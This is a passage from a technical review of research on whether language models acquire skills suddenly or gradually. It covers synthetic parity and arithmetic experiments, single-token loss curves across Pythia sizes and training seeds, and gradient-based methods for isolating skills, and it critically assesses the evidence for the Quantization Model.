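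### Changing the order of learning

In the full version of hierarchical sparse parity, Minniti and colleagues arranged the tasks in trees. Each root task is the parity of two bits. Every other task combines its parent's answer with a two-bit parity of its own, again through a NAND gate. The network receives the bits, a label for the task and the right answer, but no information about the tree.

Solving a child task from scratch is harder than solving its parent because it involves more bits. An experiment tested whether frequency could outweigh this. Networks were trained on 16 parents and 32 children, and only how often each kind of task came up was changed. Three runs of each setting gave 96 parent-child pairs.

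| Frequency of a child relative to its parent | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

The reversal fits their rule that learning time is proportional to difficulty divided by frequency. If the rule holds, a typical child is two to five times as hard to learn from scratch as its parent.

If a network learns a child task before its parent, it must have learned the child directly, without building on the parent. Minniti and colleagues checked this by reconstructing the total loss from the learning times of the separate tasks. At a ratio of five, assuming direct learning gave about half the error of assuming that every child depends on its parent. The same target functions can therefore produce a hierarchy of skills or a collection of shortcuts, depending on the data mixture.

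In a deeper tree of 60 tasks, learning time depended far more on a task's frequency $p$ than on its depth. It scaled as $p^{-0.98}$, very close to the inverse relationship that did not appear in multitask sparse parity, and each level of depth increased it by only about 14 per cent.

Minniti and colleagues then set the frequencies in larger trees so that the Quantization Model's formulas should apply. The parameter exponents, fitted across networks of ten widths, showed good agreement, at 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32 for built-in $a$ values of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34. The data exponents, each from a single training run on 4,088 tasks, were less stable.

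| Built-in $a$ | Predicted data exponent | Fit to the whole range | Fit to the earlier half | Fit to the later half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The fits to the whole range look fairly close to the theory, but the slope falls from the first half of the range to the second in every run, in one case by a factor of nearly four. Each half covers only about a doubling of the data. The agreement therefore depends on the range used for the fit, and these runs do not establish a stable power law.

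### Arithmetic with a chosen mix of difficulties

Wang and colleagues used a task in which learning times vary with difficulty rather than frequency. A transformer has to evaluate expressions that use addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23, so 15 + 12 gives 4. The expressions range in length from 1 to 10, and longer ones require more operations. The loss is computed only on the answer, and guessing uniformly at random among the 23 possible answers gives a loss of 3.14 nats.

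When all ten lengths were equally common, the average loss fell in a nearly straight line and showed no clear power law. The network learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. On most individual expressions, the loss stayed at the level of guessing, then fell to near zero over a fairly short stretch of training and remained there. Equal drops at evenly spaced times should produce a nearly straight line.

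The shape of the individual drops made little difference. Wang and colleagues grouped the expressions by learning time, averaged the drops within each group and lined up the averages. A single shape accounted for 86 per cent of the pattern, and two shapes for 95 per cent. They then replaced every drop with the same average drop, keeping only the measured learning times, and could still reproduce how fast the total loss fell at each point in training. This is more a consistency check than a prediction, because the learning times come from the same loss curves they are supposed to explain.

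Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers resumed training from step 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 and shifted 10 percentage points of the sampling from expressions the network had learned very early in the original run to ones it had learned soon after the chosen step. The network then reached a target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast, respectively. Individual drops in loss did not become consistently steeper, but more of them came early. Extra examples of expressions learned much earlier or later had little effect.

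Wang and colleagues also trained a model on a skewed mixture, in which the frequency of a length $L$ falls as $L^{-2}$. Expressions of length 1 then make up 65 per cent of the data and those of length 10 only 0.65 per cent. As before, the network learned short expressions before long ones, the drops had similar shapes, and the learning times reproduced the speed of the total fall. But the researchers report no fitted exponent, so the run does not show that a skewed mixture turns the straight line into a power law. Ten levels of difficulty would also be a narrow basis for a power law. They also skewed the test set, which changes the average curve even if the network learns every expression at the same time as before.

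Changing the mixture only modestly changed the order in which the network learned expressions. On a common test set, the orders under the two mixtures had a correlation of 0.87, even though expressions of length 10 were about 15 times rarer in the skewed data. The orders agreed less for expressions the network learned late. Learning times can therefore differ even when all skills are equally common, which the Quantization Model does not allow for.

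### Progress that the loss does not show

One objection to these experiments is that the network may develop the skills gradually even though the loss drops suddenly. Barak and colleagues found good evidence of this in sparse parity. If training were a blind search for the right positions, some runs would succeed very early by luck, but none did in a million trials. The learning time also depended mainly on the network's starting weights, and much less on which random examples it saw.

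They also analysed an idealised network in which the gradual progress is easy to follow. It divides the input into $k$ blocks of $m$ bits, with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum over each block and multiplies the sums. All weights start at 1. On average, training changes only the weights on the relevant bits, and each of these grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With three blocks, the common value $w$ of the relevant weights follows

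$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad w(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

The irrelevant bits in a block add noise of about $\sqrt{m}$, so the relevant bit has little influence on the answer until $w$ is of a similar size. With 10,000 bits per block, the error rate doesn't fall to 49 per cent until $w$ has grown 35-fold and 97 per cent of the learning time has passed. With 100 bits per block, it falls to 49 per cent after 67 per cent of the learning time. Barak and colleagues prove that this share of the learning time approaches 100 per cent as the blocks grow. The relevant weights grow throughout the plateau, but for most of that time their growth barely affects the error.

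Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, found something similar in transformers. They trained models on ten standard problems, such as adding binary numbers and searching a graph, with increasing amounts of computation. In six of the ten, the loss changed little over a wide range of computation and then fell rapidly. The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a given quantity from a network's internal activity. In several tasks, the probes detected useful intermediate results, which the researchers call quiet features, before the loss fell. In binary addition, these included some of the carry bits.

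To test whether the models use these features, the researchers erased the direction that a probe had found. In 16-bit addition, erasing the carry raised the loss from almost zero to 0.03, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. Erasing another quiet feature, the next bit of the first number, made no difference in 16-bit addition but raised the loss to 0.79 in 32-bit addition. The losses before erasure show that the addition models had already solved the task, so the test shows that a finished model relies on such a feature, but not that the early version of the feature caused the later drop in loss. Many quiet features became harder to detect after the drop, perhaps because the models had switched to a different representation.

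Naidu and colleagues suggest that the plateau exists because a model with only some of the necessary parts still gets the answer wrong. Nanda gives the same explanation for why circuits form abruptly, and it also fits the parity results.

The averaging argument requires only that the loss on each skill falls within a short stretch, so hidden progress does not undermine it. Hidden progress is a greater problem for the idea that a network either has a quantum or lacks it. In the idealised parity network, a skill is partly present for most of training, and only its effect on the loss is all-or-nothing. Gradual progress does help to explain why skills would have fairly predictable learning times, as the Quantization Model requires. If the network found each skill by chance, learning times would vary much more from run to run.

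### From synthetic tasks to text

The parity experiments show that ordinary training can produce sudden gains on individual skills while the total loss falls smoothly, even with only 64 skills. In the arithmetic experiments, the spread of learning times largely determined the shape of the total loss curve. An even spread gave a nearly straight line, and moving the learning times made the loss fall faster. But the researchers built separate skills into these tasks, chose how often each would come up, and used problems in which a partial solution lowers the loss little or not at all. In natural text, even a rough estimate of how often one word follows another lowers the loss.

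These tasks support averaging over examples much more strongly than overlap within a single prediction. Only the two-step curve demonstrates such overlap directly, and compositional parity shows that an input can need several skills without its loss falling any more gradually. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their account on natural language, and that complex skills might develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

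## Loss curves of single tokens in real language models

Researchers have no full list of the skills that natural text requires, but they can measure a real model's loss on individual tokens. A single-token curve shows the loss on one token in a fixed passage over a training run or across models of increasing size.

### Seven sizes of Pythia

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The models range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and each had trained on about 300 billion tokens. Over the six smallest models, the mean loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, the value used in the worked example earlier. They excluded the largest model from the fit because it did not follow the trend.

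Token losses in the Pythia models do not split into two groups as subtask losses do in multitask sparse parity, where a trained network has either nearly solved a subtask or performs at chance on it. Losses close to zero are by far the most common, and larger models have more of them, but these tokens add very little to the mean. Most of the mean comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (about 3.5 to 7 nats), where the model gave the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000.

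The absence of two groups counts against the simplest version of the Quantization Model, in which every quantum lowers the loss from the same starting value to the same final one. It is only weak evidence against sudden learning, because the lowest achievable loss differs between tokens. If ten words are equally likely to come next, for example, even a perfect model has a loss of 2.3 nats. Sudden drops between many different pairs of starting and final losses would together produce one broad distribution.

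On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several, which is why Michaud and colleagues think that most tokens draw on several quanta whose effects add up. Each curve has only seven points, so it shows only roughly how sudden an improvement was. Neighbouring models differ in size by a factor of 2.6 on average, and a gain spread evenly over a doubling of size could look like a single step.

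### A sigmoid for every token

Wang and colleagues did a much larger study, with more than 110 training runs on Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters and their longest run used 300 billion tokens, but these were separate runs.

| Axis | Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion | 300 billion | 1, plus 2 repeats |
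| Data | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion | 50 |
| Model size | about 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion | 60 |

They fitted the loss on each token $i$ with a falling sigmoid, which is the logistic curve turned upside down:

$$\ell_i(x) \approx v_i + \Delta_i\left[1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_i(x-t_i)}}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the position on the axis, $v_i$ the loss after the drop, $\Delta_i$ the size of the drop, $t_i$ the learning time and $\lambda_i$ the sharpness. $\Delta_i$ is negative for a token whose loss rises. The slope of the fitted curve is a bell-shaped pulse centred on $t_i$, and the average slope across tokens is the rate at which the aggregate loss falls.

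As in their arithmetic experiments, Wang and colleagues lined up the pulses and averaged them into one typical pulse, $g$. They call the distribution of the learning times the learning-time spectrum. If every token had exactly this pulse, the aggregate loss would fall at the rate

$$-\frac{dL}{dx} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x-t_i)$$

so that the number of tokens learned around each point would determine the shape of the whole curve.

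This reconstruction closely matched the real slope along all three axes. The published figures for the match come from smaller checks, which used a 19-million-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens. Across four combinations of data and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the reconstruction accounted for 95.5 to 98.8 per cent of the variation in the slope.

The spectrum had a heavy tail and roughly followed a power law, but this isn't separate evidence. If the reducible loss falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, its slope falls as $x^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and with equal pulses the spectrum must do the same. The success of the equal pulses is more informative, because counting tokens would not have predicted the slope if each late-learned token had reduced the loss much more than each early one. The Quantization Model assumes that every quantum reduces the loss equally, and on this evidence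 that is a reasonable simplification.

The drops are fairly modest, with a median of 0.815. If the losses are in nats, as usual, a drop of that size means that the model slightly more than doubled the probability of the right token. Few tokens can therefore be going from a blind guess to near certainty.

On average, the model learned tokens in books, papers and general web text first, then those in mathematics and factual text, and finally those in reasoning problems, question-and-answer text and code. It learned rare tokens later than common ones. Wang and colleagues also measured how much preceding text a model needs to recover 90 per cent of its full performance on a token. Learning time rose steadily with this length, up to contexts of more than 256 tokens. This rise would be expected from Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, in which more data allows a model to use words further back.

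An intervention gives the learning times some causal support. Wang and colleagues trained a reference model of 290 million parameters and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of candidate text. They then ranked passages by the share of their tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the high-ranking passages and fewer of the low-ranking ones, the validation loss fell 11 per cent faster. (The gains in their arithmetic experiments were much larger, but there they could choose individual problems. A passage mixes tokens with many different learning times.)

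This result supports the premise that learning times differ widely, and it shows that one run can usefully predict them for another. It doesn't show that the individual gains are sudden, because passages whose loss is about to fall quickly would be good training material even if every token improved gradually. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted a smooth power law to the loss on each passage and kept shifting the training data towards the passages with the most predicted improvement. This method worked about as well, with a speed-up of 12 per cent, even though it didn't model sudden drops in loss.

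### How sudden is a fitted transition?

A sigmoid can fit a gradual fall in loss very well. If a loss falls in a straight line from the start of training to the end, the best sigmoid with plateaus at the starting and final losses still accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation. Only the sigmoid's width shows how gradual the fall was, because going from 10 to 90 per cent complete takes up 88 per cent of the run. The case for sudden learning therefore depends on the widths of the fitted transitions and hardly at all on the quality of the fits.

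As with any logistic curve, the part between 10 and 90 per cent is about $4.4/\lambda_i$ wide. Wang and colleagues give a median sharpness of 0.313, so the typical width is 14 units along the axis. They don't state the unit, which is a serious omission. A width of 14 is 7 per cent of the learning time for a token learned at 200 units, but 70 per cent for one learned at 20, which most people would consider too gradual to call a step. For the logistic skill described earlier, which starts from a thousandth of its final strength, the width is 64 per cent of the learning time, measured to the middle of the fall.

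The centres of the sigmoids that Wang and colleagues fitted are better evidence that the early plateaus are real. If each token's loss declined exponentially from the start, as in the gradual population of tokens described earlier, its curve would have the same shape as the tail of a sigmoid, and the fitted centre would lie at or before the beginning of training. The fitted centres are instead spread through the run. Unless noise has scattered them, many tokens must have improved little at first and faster later.

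The pulses also had similar widths throughout training, since Wang and colleagues aligned them by shifting them without stretching. In the logistic model, a skill with a tenth of the frequency takes ten times as long both to begin its rise and to complete it, so tokens learned ten times later should have transitions ten times as wide. Similar widths fit the domino effect better, because there each skill takes about the same time to learn once learning starts. However, a fit can't measure a transition narrower than the gap between saved checkpoints, so some early transitions may be narrower than they appear.

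Wang and colleagues averaged the pulses for seven categories of text, such as code and mathematics, and each average had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall pulse (1 would mean an identical shape). This similarity is less impressive than it sounds, because the slope of a fitted sigmoid is always a symmetrical bell, and two such bells have a cosine similarity of about 0.97 even when one is 1.5 times as wide as the other. Averaging within a category also removes most of the differences between its tokens.

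*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* instead fits power laws to the loss curves of individual tokens, using OLMo-2, an open language model, trained on several amounts of data. The curves varied greatly and were often noisy, with no obvious formula in common. Most of the fitted power laws sloped downwards. Wang and colleagues reject the idea that the loss on each token follows a power law, but mainly from looking at representative curves. A direct test would compare how well a sigmoid and a power law with the same number of adjustable constants predict the same held-out checkpoints.

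### One drop or several

Fitting one sigmoid per token also hides any further steps. Suppose half of a token's improvement comes suddenly 40 per cent of the way through a run and the other half at 60 per cent. A single sigmoid accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation, but it shows one transition, centred halfway through the run and lasting 32 per cent of it. If one drop is much larger than the other, the sigmoid mostly follows the larger one. Wang and colleagues accept this limitation and use the sigmoid only to locate a token's dominant drop. They have published a million of their token curves, so other researchers could test whether fitting two or more steps predicts held-out checkpoints better than fitting one.

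Their view of how skills combine differs from that of Michaud and colleagues. They suggest that a token becomes easy only when the model has acquired every regularity needed to predict it, so that

$$t(\text{token}) \approx \max_{r}\, t(r)$$

where $r$ runs over the regularities that the token needs. This makes skills conjunctive, so a token that needs ten of them has one sharp drop, whereas Michaud and colleagues' additive reading predicts ten partial improvements.

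The maximum rule is part of a rough explanation of why learning times should follow a power law. Language has levels, from common word pairs up to abstract patterns, and each level has more possible regularities than the one below, though each of them is rarer. In an invented example, each level has three times as many regularities as the last, and each one is a quarter as common and takes four times as long to learn. Moving up one level then multiplies the share of tokens involved by 3/4 and the learning time by 4. The share of tokens still unlearned at time $t$ therefore falls roughly as $t^{-0.21}$, because $\ln(4/3)/\ln 4 = 0.21$. In the Quantization Model, the same frequencies give $a = 0.26$ and a training-step exponent of $a/(a+1)$, which is also 0.21. The two accounts therefore give the same exponent for the total loss but different loss curves for single tokens. Wang and colleagues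 did not measure any regularities in text, so the maximum rule remains a conjecture.

The observations in the two studies are easier to reconcile than the interpretations. The Pythia models differ more than 300-fold in parameters, while the models on Wang and colleagues' size axis differ 12-fold in computation per token. If we treat these measures as comparable, the narrower range covers about 43 per cent of the wider one on a logarithmic scale. If a token had two steps placed at random in the Pythia range, both would lie within the narrower range 18 per cent of the time, and exactly one would 49 per cent of the time. So of the two-step tokens that improved at all in the narrower range, nearly three quarters would seem to have a single step.

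The scale of the training-step axis has a similar effect. The sigmoid formula treats steps linearly, so drops at steps 1,000 and 10,000 of a 100,000-step run both fall in the first tenth and can look like one early drop, though they would be far apart on a logarithmic scale.

Both sets of findings would make sense if one skill typically provides most of a token's improvement and several others refine the prediction. A sigmoid fit would then capture the main drop, and the smaller drops would be visible over a wide enough range of model sizes. Tokens that depend equally on many skills learned at scattered times should appear in Wang and colleagues' data as very wide transitions. The full distribution of the dimensionless product $\lambda_i t_i$, which compares each token's learning time with the width of its transition, would show how common such tokens are.

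### How noise produces false steps

Loss curves for single tokens are much less orderly than the aggregate curve. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, followed about 320,000 validation tokens during training. The loss fell notably on only 26 per cent of them, stayed low on 51 per cent, stayed high on about 11 per cent and rose on 12 per cent. Many of the tokens whose loss stayed low or high overall still had large fluctuations in loss. Adding more hidden skills cannot explain the rises, because every additive skill lowers the loss. Some learning must make particular predictions worse, as induction heads did for "Mrs Potter".

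Fluctuations also produce false steps if one searches enough curves. Suppose a token's loss has no trend and is equally likely to be high or low in each of seven models. Six of the $2^7 = 128$ possible patterns are a run of high values followed by a run of low ones, so 4.7 per cent of such tokens would show one clean drop by chance. Among 10 million tokens, that would be about 470,000 convincing examples.

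Michaud and colleagues reasonably present their sharpest and smoothest curves as extreme examples, so the sharp ones cannot establish how common sudden learning is. Counting the equally clean upward steps would give only a rough minimum for the number of downward steps that come from noise rather than sudden learning, because noise on top of a gradual decline produces more downward steps than upward ones.

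A training run with many checkpoints makes this kind of accident much less likely if the fluctuations at neighbouring checkpoints are independent. But a fluctuation that lasts for thousands of steps can still look like a plateau. Wang and colleagues divided training into ten intervals and picked five tokens with a strong signal from each, so their gallery of raw curves is open to the same objection as the extreme examples from Pythia.

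Aligning the curves can make the problem worse. Each fitted centre tends to lie where noise made the fall steepest. Lining up these centres puts the chance falls in the same place while the other irregularities cancel out, so the average looks more like a step than a typical curve does. Wang and colleagues partly guard against this because their fit allows rises as well as falls, so tokens with nothing but noise should contribute upward and downward pulses about equally. This does not prevent the same effect in tokens whose loss declines gradually with noise.

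A simple control would be to estimate each token's learning time in one training run and use it to align the same token's curve from another run. False steps would disappear when the aligned curves are averaged, while real steps with a consistent learning time across runs would remain.

### The same prediction in many runs

Wang and colleagues compared three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different seeds. For the tokens they show, the loss dropped at similar times and in similar ways in all three runs. They take this as evidence that the text, rather than optimiser noise, determines the timing. This is good evidence for those tokens, but Wang and colleagues chose them as representative and report no measure of agreement over the whole test set.

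*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) supports this with a broader comparison, which recorded the loss on a million unseen tokens in five training runs. The loss on many tokens rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent from run to run, so they could not have been pure noise. The loss on frequent tokens varied less between runs, and the models learned these tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them. But the paper also describes some learning as gradual, with models first learning the statistics of short word sequences and then slowly refining their predictions of rarer ones.

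In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that the timing of a sudden gain can vary considerably. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. They selected a few individual predictions, such as the last item of a repeated string, the next number in a list, or the right name in a sentence about two people. For each run, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

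On the repeated string, all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models succeeded earlier in training on average, though the timing varied between runs of the same size. In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

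However, a plot of a token's probability can show a sudden jump even when its loss falls steadily. If the loss falls from 7 nats to 0 in seven equal steps, the probability rises from 0.001 to only 0.05 over the first four steps, then to 0.14, 0.37 and 1 over the last three.

A second experiment by Baherwani and colleagues avoids this difficulty. They recorded the attention patterns (the weights that each attention head gives to earlier positions) at the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the model from just before the jump. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain, so most of it came from a specific change inside the model between the two checkpoints.

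Baherwani and colleagues also found that the jump in the copying task came at different times for different strings, although the 410-million-parameter models mostly used overlapping sets of attention heads for them. They suspect that a model may learn a procedure all at once and separately learn, at different rates, when to apply it. If they are right, a single skill can keep lowering the loss over a long stretch of training, and even the aggregate loss on that skill's tokens would fall smoothly.

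In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of chance with many more seeds. In one experiment they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. The smallest models all failed. The runs abruptly split into a group that did well and a group that did badly at three layers when they varied the depth, and at two heads per layer when they varied the width. Above those sizes, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The most common result therefore jumped at a certain size, even though the average over seeds improved more smoothly.

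The same happened with a pretrained language model. Training large models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with exam-style multiple-choice questions. They ran each mixture with 80 seeds. When questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most runs scored close to zero because they did not produce answers in the right format. At 10 per cent, one group of runs was still near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored about 25 per cent or more. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all runs already reached that level at 10 per cent.

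The distribution of loss on the questions across seeds also had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001), so scoring each answer as right or wrong does not fully explain the multiple peaks. The distribution of ordinary language-modelling loss across the 80 runs had one smooth peak.

Different runs can reach nearly the same aggregate loss without learning the same skills, because the differences average out over many skills. Suppose that 400 skills are borderline at a given model size, so that each run has an independent, even chance of learning each one, and that each skill learned lowers the aggregate loss by 0.0003 nats. The average reduction is then 0.06 nats, with a standard deviation between runs of only 0.003 nats.

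The accounts of single-token learning predict different results for repeated runs. The table describes one token at the point where, averaged over seeds, it has made about half of its total improvement.

| How models learn the token | Losses of different seeds at the same checkpoint | One seed over time |
|---|---|---|
| One skill, at a random time | Two peaks for much of training | One lasting drop, at a different time in each run |
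| One skill, at a predictable time | Two peaks, but only briefly | One lasting drop, at about the same time in each run |
| Ten conjunctive skills, at random times | Two peaks | One lasting drop, when the last skill arrives |
| Ten equal additive skills, at random times | One broad peak | Ten small, lasting drops |
| Gradual improvement | One narrow peak | A steady decline |
| Little learning, much noise | One peak, with runs changing places | Jumps that soon reverse |

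A token that depends on many skills and one that is learned gradually both have a single peak, so they have to be distinguished by the width of the peak. If each of $m$ equal additive skills independently has a 50 per cent chance of having been learned, the standard deviation between seeds is $1/(2\sqrt{m})$ of the total fall in loss, or 16 per cent for ten skills and 11 per cent for twenty. After averaging out the short-term noise within each run, one could therefore estimate the number of skills from the spread between seeds. The estimate would fail if the learning times were predictable, because the losses would then be similar across seeds regardless of the number of skills.

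Zhao and colleagues' experiments match the predictions for a skill learned at random or for several conjunctive skills, and Baherwani and colleagues' runs look similar. Both groups chose abilities that are known or expected to appear suddenly, so their results show that the pattern exists in real models but not how common it is in ordinary text. Chang and colleagues' million tokens are a more representative sample, and the timing in that sample was more consistent. The type of skill may explain the difference. Common word sequences provide a strong training signal from the start, whereas learning an attention pattern that is useful only when several heads work together may depend more on the starting weights.

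Random learning times contradict the strict order of the Quantization Model but barely change its power law. If each skill's learning time is multiplied by an independent random factor of moderate spread, the tail of the learning times keeps the same exponent and only the constant in front changes. The aggregate loss also becomes slightly smoother.

The consequences are more serious for the Pythia curves across model sizes, because each of the seven points comes from a separate training run. Suppose a token depends on one skill, and the chance of learning it rises from zero in the smallest model to certainty in the largest. By luck, the second model might learn the skill, the third might not, and all the larger ones might. The token's loss would then improve at two different sizes, even though it depends on only one skill. A token that depends on many skills would instead show intermediate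 losses that recur when researchers repeat the training at the same size. The ten seeds that Baherwani and colleagues used would allow this comparison for models of up to 410 million parameters.

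## Looking for separate skills inside trained language models

Repeated training runs can show whether a token's loss falls in one step or several, but not what the model learned at each step. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's gradients, parameters or internal activity.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

If a model predicts two tokens with the same internal mechanism, the gradients of their losses should point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues used this idea to search for quanta. They computed the gradient for each token and measured the angle between every pair of gradients. They then grouped the tokens with spectral clustering, a standard method that uses only the similarities between pairs of items.

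The calculation takes a lot of compute, so they used the smallest Pythia model and 10,000 tokens from the Pile. They chose only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability of at least 90 per cent. When the model predicts a token badly, there may be no mechanism to find, and they also expected well-predicted tokens to be monogenic more often.

When they asked for 400 clusters, many of them made sense. In one cluster, the model continues numerical sequences, and the next number differs from case to case. In another, it predicts the line break in text with lines of a fixed width. In most clusters, the token to predict is always the same, but the contexts usually have something in common too. Other clusters have no clear theme.

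Michaud and colleagues also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a repeated phrase. Such tokens are very common, and the method had trouble grouping them together in early experiments. This failure is worrying because copying by induction heads is the best-documented case of a separate skill in language models.

If each cluster is a quantum, its size estimates how often the model uses that quantum. The Pythia exponent of 0.083 implies that cluster size should fall with rank as a power of −1.083. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of about −1.24 between the 100th and 1,000th largest clusters, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. This agrees with the prediction, but would also agree with many others. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows slopes from −1.04 to −1.44, which in the Quantization Model correspond to values of $a$ from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both the Pythia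 exponent and the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35. Halving the reducible loss would take more than 30 million times as many parameters if $a$ were 0.04, and about five times as many if it were 0.44.

A test on multitask sparse parity, where the slope was known to be −1.4, gave about −1.1. The estimate was off by about 0.3 even though every input in that task needs exactly one skill.

Natural text is harder still, because the method restricts each token to one cluster, which Michaud and colleagues admit is probably unrealistic there. Suppose a token depends equally on two mechanisms whose gradients are at right angles. Its gradient then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the gradients of tokens that use only one of the two mechanisms. With ten mechanisms, the similarity falls to 0.32. The algorithm still assigns the token to a single cluster. It also returns as many clusters as the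 researcher requests, and would divide even a continuous range of behaviour into 400 clusters, so the clusters are not evidence that skills are discrete.

### Splitting the loss on one token

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA), a method that lets a token belong to several groups. Each training step moves the model through a space with one dimension for every parameter. If different skills depend on movement in different directions, the change in a token's loss can be split between those directions.

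Between two neighbouring checkpoints, the parameters change by $\Delta\theta$. The loss on token $i$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta\ell_i \approx \sum_b (b\cdot\nabla\ell_i)\,(b\cdot\Delta\theta)$$

where each $b$ is a direction of length one, at right angles to all the others. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along $b$, and the second is the distance that training moved the parameters along $b$. (The full method adds a correction for curvature, which made little difference in practice.) Adding up the terms for one direction over the course of training gives a separate curve for that token along that direction. A clustering algorithm then groups tokens with similar curves, one direction at a time.

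A model has far too many directions to examine, so Kangaslahti and colleagues selected a subset. At regular checkpoints, they added the direction in which the average loss curved most sharply, after excluding the directions they already had. They dropped any direction along which the average loss did not fall over the whole run.

They first tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer is a token. To predict the tens digit, the model has to add two digits and determine whether to carry a 1 from the ones. If it can add but not carry, two candidates remain, so its loss falls from 2.30 nats, the level of guessing among ten digits, to about 0.69. Learning to carry removes the remaining loss. The loss on this token can therefore fall in two steps, one for each skill.

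Clustering 5,000 answer tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but did not isolate carrying. In the best cluster, 51 per cent of the tokens involved a carry, hardly more than the 47 per cent expected among the tens and hundreds digits of random sums. Splitting the loss by direction first produced a cluster that was 97 per cent carries and contained about three quarters of the carry tokens that the algorithm had grouped. When the loss was split by individual parameters instead, the best cluster was 79 per cent carries.

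For ordinary English, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens outside its training data. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the test of lowering the average loss, and 22 of those had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction had one cluster of appositive noun phrases, which rename the noun before them, and a second cluster of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. When the loss on one of these clusters fell along that direction, the loss on the other rose, usually by less.

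Some of these clusters changed suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss curves remained smooth. Clustering the ordinary curves showed sudden changes only very early in training. Additive overlap predicts this pattern, and the study is the most direct attempt so far to observe it in natural text. But the grammatical labels would be stronger evidence if we knew how many randomly assembled clusters would also receive one. The run was also very short, at 115 million training tokens, whereas induction heads did not form until about 2.5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied.

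### How the choice of directions affects the result

The same change in loss can be split in many ways, because any set of perpendicular directions can replace another that covers the same space. In a hypothetical example, training moves first along direction A, which teaches one skill, and later along direction B, which teaches another. The loss on a token that needs only the first skill falls by 1 nat during the first movement and does not change during the second.

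We can also measure the same token along two new directions, one halfway between A and B and the other halfway between A and the opposite of B.

| Change in the token's loss, in nats | First movement | Second movement |
|---|---|---|
| Along A | −1 | 0 |
| Along B | 0 | 0 |
| Along the direction between A and B | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Along the direction between A and the opposite of B | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total, with either pair of directions | −1 | 0 |

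Someone who looked only at the third row would see a late breakthrough on a token whose loss did not change at that point. The false gain cancels in the total, but a researcher who studies one direction at a time may not notice this. Before clustering the curves for each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues also discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it. On average, these were 47 per cent of the tokens in arithmetic and 53 per cent in English, so the clusters left out many of the rises that cancel false gains.

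The result also depends on how the researchers define a breakthrough. They find the moment when each curve's slope changes most, and they call a cluster's breakthrough hidden if this moment comes, on average, after the ordinary loss has levelled off. Every curve has such a moment, even a flat one with a little noise. By this definition, 35.5 per cent of the arithmetic clusters had a hidden breakthrough, but this figure does not measure how large or sudden the changes were.

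Kangaslahti and colleagues compared their directions with random ones. With random directions, the best cluster was still 90 per cent carries, so finding the skill did not depend much on the choice of directions. But the share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs fell to 3.1 per cent, which suggests that noise alone rarely produces them. The drop also means that nearly all the late breakthroughs depend on using high-curvature directions.

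Those directions may isolate real events that a random direction would mix with everything else. Alternatively, picking directions because the loss has high curvature along them may favour training curves with abrupt bends. A useful control would be to apply POLCA to a model with fixed features, which learns each mode gradually. If POLCA found many hidden breakthroughs there too, the ones in language models would be much less convincing.

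### Features that have no definite number

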